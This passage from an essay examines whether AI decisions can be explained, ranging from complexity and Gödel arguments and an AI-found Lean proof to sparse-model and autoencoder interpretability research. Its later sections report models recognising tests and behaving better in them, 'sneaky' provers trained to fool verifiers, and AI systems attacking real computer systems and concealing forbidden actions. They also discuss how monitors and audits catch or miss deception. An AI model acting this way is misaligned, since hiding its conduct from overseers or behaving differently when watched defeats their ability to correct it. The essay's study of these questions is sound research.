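Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, puts the compression argument in a cleaner form. Rao treats the AI as a function f and the explanation as another function g that approximates it. The Kolmogorov complexity K(f) is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes f. Rao's theorem is that if

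K(g) < K(f) − c

for a constant c that depends only on the type of computer, then f(x) ≠ g(x) for at least one input x. The proof is short. If f and g agreed on every input, the program for g would also compute f, so the shortest program for f couldn't be longer than the one for g.

The theorem applies to every model, random or not. It is close to true by definition, and it guarantees only that an explanation will give at least one wrong answer. If the mortgage network takes 100 yes-or-no inputs, there are about 10^30 possible applicants. An explanation satisfies the theorem if it is wrong about just one of them, whom the bank will almost certainly never meet.

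Rao also considers explanations that are allowed some error. Let κ(δ) be the complexity of the simplest explanation whose error is at most δ. κ(0) equals K(f), and κ(δ) never rises as δ grows. How fast it falls depends on the model. For smooth functions, Rao divides the range of inputs into a grid and records one value per cell. With ten slices per input, the grid has 100 cells for two inputs and 10^100 for a hundred.

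Rao concludes from this that any reasonably accurate explanation grows exponentially with the number of inputs. But the grid shows only that an explanation of that size is enough, and a much shorter one may exist. For example, one line can describe a function that refuses every applicant, even if the function has a hundred inputs. Rao also finds that an explanation can be much simpler if it only has to be accurate in one region of inputs, which is often all an applicant needs.

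### Gödel's theorem

The third argument is based on Kurt Gödel's first incompleteness theorem. Roughly, if a consistent set of axioms is strong enough for ordinary arithmetic, and a computer can list them, then some true statements about whole numbers cannot be proved from those axioms. Yampolskiy maps AI decisions onto conjectures about whole numbers, and explanations onto proofs. Since some true conjectures are unprovable, he concludes that some decisions are unexplainable.

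In the mortgage example, an explanation was an account of how the network reached its answer, but here it is a proof that the answer is right. When a program refuses an applicant, it does so after a finite number of steps. A log of those steps may be far too long to read, but it proves that this program gives this output for this applicant. Gödel's theorem doesn't rule out such proofs, because ordinary arithmetic can prove every true statement of the form "this program, given this input, stops with this output".

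The theorem could matter to a separate question, which is whether the decision was right. An AI might correctly guess that a conjecture is true even though it can't be proved from the standard axioms. Nobody could prove the guess right without adding new axioms, although the log would still record how the AI arrived at it. But this kind of decision is very unusual. A mortgage refusal, for example, can't be justified by proving a theorem of arithmetic.

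To apply Gödel's result to AI, Yampolskiy would need a mapping under which a decision has an explanation exactly when its conjecture has a proof. He doesn't supply one, and he notes that he isn't claiming the mapping would "preserve semantics of the subject". The argument fails because, without such a mapping, we can't infer that a decision has no explanation from the fact that its conjecture has no proof.

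Yampolskiy makes a better point in the same part of the paper when he says that a proof can exist but be too long for anyone to survey. This point doesn't depend on Gödel's theorems, and it leads to his argument about the limits of human understanding.

### The gap in intelligence

Understanding some ideas takes more intelligence than some people have. Yampolskiy notes that universities test applicants for this reason, and that a five-year-old who asks where babies come from hears about a seed and an egg instead of DNA. He thinks the gap between a superintelligence and an adult may be larger than the gap between an adult and a child, in which case no one could understand some of the superintelligence's exact explanations. He predicts that people will be unable to understand concepts that require an IQ above 250, because no one has ever tested that high.

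The IQ figure is weak evidence. IQ ranks people against one another, usually on a scale with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. About one person in 10^23 would reach 250 on that scale, so nobody would score that high however much humans could understand.

His comparison with classes of machines is more precise. A finite automaton has a fixed number of internal states, so it can't keep count of an unlimited number of open brackets, and therefore can't check whether the brackets in a formula match however deeply they are nested. A machine with a stack, a memory it can keep adding to, can. Yampolskiy compares people to the weaker machine and superintelligence to the stronger one. But the weaker machine is limited only by its memory, and people can add to theirs with pencil and paper. He concedes that people would be in the same class as the AI "given infinite time", and claims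 only that they will fail in practice.

So his claim is about time and effort. But when the Future of Life Institute's interviewer asked whether it applied to any timescale or only a short one, he answered that timescale wasn't meaningful and that the problem was overall complexity. People hold about seven items in short-term memory, he said, while the system might use a million variables. He accepted that notes, computers and narrow AI tools help, but thought a significant gap would remain. The size of that gap is an empirical question, and he doesn't estimate it.

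The physicist David Deutsch argues instead that people can in principle understand anything that can be explained, because tools can make up for limits of memory and speed. Teaching gives this some support, since students now learn in a term what once took a genius to discover. Yampolskiy agrees that understanding an algorithm takes less intelligence than inventing it. But an explanation that took a thousand years to learn could still be comprehensible in Deutsch's sense, even though nobody alive could use it.

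*Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023) provides some direct evidence from chess. The researchers extracted concepts from AlphaZero that appeared to go beyond existing human knowledge, then showed four top grandmasters positions that illustrated them. All four got better at solving such positions, so a large gap in playing strength doesn't by itself prevent teaching. The study is small, though, and tested only concepts that the researchers had managed to extract. Solving more positions is also far from completely understanding why AlphaZero prefers one move to another.

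### A proof that nobody had read

A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, is a harder test. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found it with the company's AI, Claude, and released it on November 20, 2026. It consisted of about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Yampolskiy writes that the ideal explanation of a decision is a proof that it is correct, and this proof met that standard even though no human had read all of it.

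Checking the proof of the Riemann Hypothesis took about a day. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it after dozens of people had compiled the code and several independent programs had accepted the proof. The statement left the explanation of the new ideas to later work. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard said, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true" (quoted in McBurnett, *After the heroes*, 2026). In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Terence Tao (2026) ranked this result the least "digested" of three announced on November 20.

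Five days after the release, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, posted a proof of the same theorems in about 76,000 lines. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that the new proof passed every check. At 1,000 lines a day, a person would need about 46 years to read the original and 11 weeks to read the new one. The first exact explanation that an AI produces can therefore be more than 200 times longer than necessary, so its length is weak evidence that people could never follow a better one. Alpöge had bet that most of his argument, about 60,000 pages when written out, would turn out to be unnecessary, according to Landymore (2026) in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*.

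But the shortest version isn't the easiest to read. Sernau's group also released an edition meant for readers, which has about 300,000 lines, four times as many.

By early December, mathematicians understood the outline of the proof much better than its core. Bartosz Naskręcki's online atlas, *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), divides the argument into one hard estimate and two well-understood steps. The hypothesis says that the zeros of a certain function, apart from some that are easy to locate, all lie on one line. The hard estimate puts an upper limit on certain sums over the primes. The first of the two steps shows that a zero to the right of the line would break this limit, and the second uses a symmetry to rule out zeros to the left.

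The estimate is the part of the proof that people can't yet read in full. Rubinstein wrote a 265-page guide with the help of three AI systems, but the November 22 draft reduces the estimate to thirteen hypotheses and proves none of them outright. The Lean code does prove the estimate, so only the explanation is incomplete. McBurnett also lists a 45-page outline of the shortened proof and a 73-page account by Jimmie Adriazola that states which steps it still assumes. On December 1, hundreds of mathematicians crowded into a Cambridge lecture theater for a talk on the proof, according to Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson expects distilling the ideas to take years, as Torres (2026) notes in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*.

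De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, argue that a real proof must be intelligible and give people insight, and that the AI proofs have met neither requirement. That is a reasonable complaint as of November. Yampolskiy's thesis is much stronger. It requires that no human could ever completely understand the proof, which a few weeks of partial progress can't show.

The outcome may also depend on Yampolskiy's phrase "by any human". Torres cites a number theorist who says the proof draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years. Specialists might together understand every part of it without any one of them understanding the whole. Under Yampolskiy's definition, that proof would be incomprehensible, but most mathematicians would probably say they understood it.

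Readability doesn't guarantee truth either. On the day Alpöge released his proof, another mathematician's 940-page proof of a more general form of the hypothesis also appeared, written without AI. Torres reports that an expert had been reading it for months, and that people using AI models found problems within about eight hours. According to McBurnett, about ninety people and their AI agents then translated it into Lean and found 293 statements that were false as printed, as well as a crucial step that was equivalent to the hypothesis itself.

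AI systems also wrote much of the explanation of Alpöge's proof. Yampolskiy warns that an advanced AI could give people believable but false explanations, tailored to what they can follow. Readers of this proof have some protection because they can check a guide against the Lean code, and Naskręcki's atlas links each step to the lines that prove it. Most decisions an AI might have to explain, such as which business strategy to follow, have no machine-checked proof to check the explanation against.

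## Large neural networks: the cost of understanding them and what safety needs

A chatbot's answer ordinarily comes with no machine-checked proof, so anyone who wants to know how the chatbot reached it has to study its neural network. Some researchers train networks that are easier to understand, and others try to explain an ordinary network after training. Measurements by both groups now provide some evidence on the two tradeoffs in language models, the networks behind chatbots.

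### Building a readable language model

A language model predicts the next token, which is a word or part of one. Its loss measures how badly it predicts. In an ordinary model, nearly every weight is nonzero, and each neuron is connected to thousands of others. For *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small models at OpenAI on Python code. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights and set the rest, which were most of them, to zero. In their sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

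To measure how easy a model was to follow, the researchers wrote 20 simple tasks, each with two possible next tokens. In one, the model must close a piece of text with a single or double quotation mark, matching the one that opened it. For each task, they looked for the smallest part of the network that could still do it with everything else frozen at its average value. They call this part a circuit and measure its size by the number of connections. Circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with the same loss.

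The circuit for quotation marks has nine connections. One neuron detects quotation marks, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. Later in the network, a component called an attention head finds the opening mark and copies its type forward, so the model outputs the matching mark.

Another circuit in the readable model helped the researchers predict mistakes. It determines whether to close a list with one bracket or two by averaging a bracket signal over all the preceding text. They reasoned that a very long list would dilute the average, so the model would close a nested list with one bracket too few. It did, and the explanation also correctly predicted the same failure in ordinary models of similar ability, which nobody could read.

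Gao and colleagues also plotted loss against circuit size, so their graph shows measured values, whereas DARPA labeled its chart "notional". Among models with the same total number of weights, those with fewer nonzero weights had smaller circuits but predicted worse, which is the accuracy–explainability tradeoff. But when they enlarged a model and kept the number of nonzero weights fixed, both its predictions and its readability improved.

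So a developer could in principle keep the accuracy by using more computing power. But sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of similar ability, both to train and to run. The researchers don't expect them ever to match the most capable models, and they found it hard to keep models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Google DeepMind's interpretability team, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), likewise saw no signs that inherently interpretable models would become efficient enough.

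Circuit size is also a rough measure of understanding. The researchers worked through only three circuits by hand, chosen because they looked simple, and each took about a day. They acknowledge that more capable models may do complex tasks in ways that "fundamentally defy simple description", which is close to what Yampolskiy believes about superintelligence.

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) used a stricter test in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*. They removed one weight at a time and asked a language model to write a short rule for when the removal mattered. A rule passed if, on text the rule-writing model had not seen, restoring the weight where the rule applied undid at least 75% of the damage and restoring it everywhere else undid at most 25%. In two sparse models, 15% and about 10% of the sampled nonzero weights had rules that passed reliably,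 compared with 1.5% and 0.4% in two ordinary models. Sparse training helps, but most nonzero weights still have no short description that passes the test. Even a passing rule describes only when a weight matters, not what it does.

### Explaining an ordinary model

At each point in its processing, a language model's internal activity is a list of thousands of numbers. Many neurons seem to respond to several unrelated things, so the list is hard to interpret directly. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites the list as a sum of a few patterns, called features, from a dictionary that may hold millions. For example, it might rewrite the activity at the word "Dallas" as "Texas" plus "large city". Researchers name a feature by looking at the texts that activate it.

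A typical sparse autoencoder learns by minimizing

‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (total strength of the active features)

where x is the original list, x̂ is the version rebuilt from features, and λ is the price of using them. LIME's formula has the same shape, with one term for infidelity and one for complexity. With a higher λ there are fewer features to read, but the copy is worse.

To measure fidelity, researchers replace x with x̂ in the running model and record how much worse the model predicts. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that inserting one of the best autoencoders of the time at a single layer usually cut a model's performance to that of one trained with less than a tenth or even a hundredth of the computation. Papers often reported the damage on a linear scale, which made it look small. A rise in loss from 1.5 to 2.0 is much worse than a rise from 4.5 to 5.0, because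 reducing loss takes more computation when it is already low. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind replied that the general point seemed true but that converting loss into computation is difficult.

Those figures are old, but Google DeepMind reported in December 2025 that the error was still significant and "shows no signs of going away". Sparse autoencoders therefore do trade fidelity for comprehensibility, though the cause could be the method rather than the networks.

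Nick Cammarata of the startup Goodfire takes roughly that view in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026). Researchers turned to autoencoders because they thought networks pack unrelated concepts into the same neurons. Much of the early evidence for this came from InceptionV1, an image classifier whose last layer had almost no readable neurons. Cammarata retrained it with later improvements to the architecture, keeping its size and training data the same, and 99–100% of the neurons in that layer became easy to interpret. Engineers had introduced those improvements to help deep layers learn, so a change meant to raise performance also made the network more readable, which is the opposite of what the tradeoff predicts.

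Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, if each neuron's positive and negative sides are counted separately. The estimate is preliminary and depends on what counts as one job. Chris Potts of Stanford called the essay little more than a hunch, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarizes an article in *MIT Technology Review*. *Media Monitor* also cites Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, who estimates that researchers understand less than 0.01% of a top model's workings.

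Both percentages could be about right, because knowing what each neuron responds to is far less than knowing how millions of them together produce an answer. Under a third standard, 0.4% of the weights passed in one of Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim's ordinary models, so here too the result depends heavily on the definition.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) presents a newer method that produces explanations in plain English. It trains one copy of a model to describe the model's internal activity in words and another copy to rebuild the activity from the description alone. A description that allows a good reconstruction must carry a lot of information about the activity. But nothing in the training explicitly rewards the description for being true or readable, and a fluent description can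 be wrong. When Anthropic audited Claude Opus 4.6 before release, the method found cases where the model had recognized a test without mentioning it. The researchers confirmed their findings with independent methods.

### Reasoning that a model writes out

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. Anyone can read it, though it may leave out or misstate what led to the answer. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) found that training a model only to get grade-school math problems right could make its solutions harder to check.

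Their remedy was a game in which a small "verifier" model learns to judge whether solutions are correct, a "helpful" prover learns to write correct solutions that the verifier accepts, and a "sneaky" prover learns to write wrong ones that fool it. As training went on, people working under time limits judged the helpful solutions more accurately and the sneaky ones less accurately. So training can make correct arguments easier to check but also make false ones more convincing, as Yampolskiy warns.

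Developers could accidentally make a model's written reasoning less informative if they change training in a way that puts pressure on what the model writes there. Written reasoning may also be getting less informative just because models are improving. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, notes that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps. OpenAI has reported that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is less monitorable than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. The UK's AI Security Institute, in *Technical primer* (2026), defines monitorability as how well people can tell, from a system's actions, outputs and other evidence, what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. These comparisons suggest that a method that works on today's models could fail on later ones, but two comparisons don't establish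 a general rule, and developers might be able to train models to write more.

### Three things safety might ask for

The most ambitious demand is to understand everything a model might do, so that people can rule out dangerous behavior. Unexplainability would prevent this, because even one unexplainable decision could be dangerous.

Narrower guarantees might still be possible. A computer could in principle check a proof that a network never produces a certain output, even if nobody could follow the proof. But someone would first have to define the forbidden behavior precisely, which is much harder for "deceives its user" than for "approves a loan above $1 million". They would then have to find a proof for an enormous network.

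A more modest goal is to detect one named property, such as whether a model has recognized that it is being tested. Google DeepMind describes a case from Anthropic, whose alignment tests had found no misaligned behavior in Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model had become good at spotting tests and behaving well in them. Researchers compared its internal activity on one pair of contrasting prompts to find a pattern associated with being tested. When they subtracted that pattern, the rate of misaligned behavior rose to about 8%. They did this while understanding very little else about what was happening inside the model. This kind of work is possible even if the model as a whole can't be explained, because a detector only has to be right often enough about one property.

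For safety, it might also be enough for an explanation to serve as one piece of evidence, weighed with behavioral tests and incident reports. Unexplainability doesn't rule out this use either, because the explanation can be incomplete and sometimes wrong, as long as people know roughly how far to trust it.

"Often enough" can be a high standard when the thing to detect is rare. Suppose a company runs a monitor on a million conversations, and the model is trying to deceive the user in one of every 10,000. The monitor catches 90% of the bad conversations and wrongly flags 1% of the good ones.

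| | Bad conversations | Good conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 100 | 999,900 |
| Flagged | 90 | 9,999 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 989,901 |

There are about 111 false alarms for every true one. If staff need five minutes to review each flag, they will spend about 840 hours finding 90 bad conversations.

A second monitor with the same error rates would help a lot if its mistakes were unrelated to the first one's. If it checked only the flagged conversations, it would flag 81 of the bad ones and about 100 of the good ones again, and reviewing these would take 15 hours. The company would miss 19 bad conversations instead of 10. But if both monitors tend to be fooled by the same harmless conversations, perhaps because both read the same written reasoning, most of the false alarms will remain. This is a reason to want a monitor that looks at internal activity, even if it is no more accurate than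 one that reads text.

### How much understanding to aim for

Yampolskiy gives two practical reasons to worry about black boxes. People who can't see the cause of a failure can't fix it, and people who get used to accepting answers without explanations won't notice if the AI starts giving wrong or manipulative ones. Both problems are real, but addressing them doesn't require a completely accurate explanation. The researchers who worked on Sonnet 4.5 repaired a broken test using a very partial explanation. Manipulation is harder to deal with, because bad business advice may take years to show its effects.

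Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) that many of AI's risks come from this opacity. A model's behavior is poor evidence about whether it is deceptive, since a deceptive model would also appear honest. Amodei wants something like an MRI scan that would reveal most of a model's problems, and he expected it within five to ten years. Anthropic aimed for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. In an early trial, one team planted a flaw in a model and several other teams found it, some with the help of interpretability tools.

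Anthropic had found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model, but Amodei thought that even a small model might contain a billion concepts. Still, a scan that finds most problems is closer to a large set of detectors than to a complete account of the model, and Yampolskiy's arguments don't rule it out.

In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argued against mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse-engineer a network from its neurons and circuits. They doubt that anyone can reduce terabytes of weights to a paragraph, because if that were possible, a far smaller model could presumably do the same job. Their argument, like a similar one by Rudin, does not rule out exact statements about part of a model.

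Their stronger point is that a summary keeps the general pattern and drops the rare exceptions, and in safety those exceptions are often the dangerous cases. Detectors have a similar weakness, because one built from common examples of deception may miss an unusual kind.

Hendrycks and Hiscott also called the returns from a decade of research "roughly nonexistent". They cited DeepMind researchers who spent months finding the neurons behind a single task in Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, and whose explanation worked less well when the format of the task changed slightly. Hendrycks and Hiscott prefer to study patterns of activity across many neurons and use them to change a model, for example to make it more honest, without explaining its parts. Meteorologists similarly forecast the weather without tracking molecules. Subtracting the test-recognition pattern from Sonnet 4.5 was an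 example of this approach, so its success supports them at least as much as it supports Amodei. But the audit of Opus 4.6 a year later makes "roughly nonexistent" look too harsh.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team reached a similar position. It gave up trying to reverse-engineer networks completely because progress had been disappointing, and now judges methods by whether they help with a concrete task. For example, the team had expected classifiers built on sparse autoencoders to cope better with unfamiliar data, but they mostly didn't. Autoencoders were still useful for discovering things nobody had thought to look for.

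Nanda had argued earlier in 2025 that interpretability would not reliably find deceptive AI. He is optimistic about using it to demonstrate misalignment, "but failure to do so tells us little" (quoted in Henry, 2026, *Whatever the Odds*). Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden goal, and that an audit would find such a goal half the time and never raise a false alarm. Finding one would prove the model has it, but finding nothing would only lower the chance from 10% to about 5%. According to Henry, Nanda doesn't think any current line of research will give highly reliable safeguards against superintelligence, but he considers the work worth funding for the systems that come before it.

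Anthropic announced its own shift in interpretability research on December 3, 2026. Lindsey writes that the interpretability team used to aim mainly at fully understanding how networks work, but over the past year has moved toward research likely to help with safety within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that models' written reasoning reveals less than it used to. Another is that Claude and other AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up actions they weren't allowed to take, and investigators want to know what led to this behavior. Fully explaining networks has proved difficult. Translating their internal activity into text is going better, and Anthropic already runs monitors based on tools that do this.

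None of this confirms Yampolskiy's thesis, because a team can drop an achievable goal that would take too long or cost too much. But Lindsey also says the tools aren't yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defense, which leaves them well short of the goal Amodei set for 2027.
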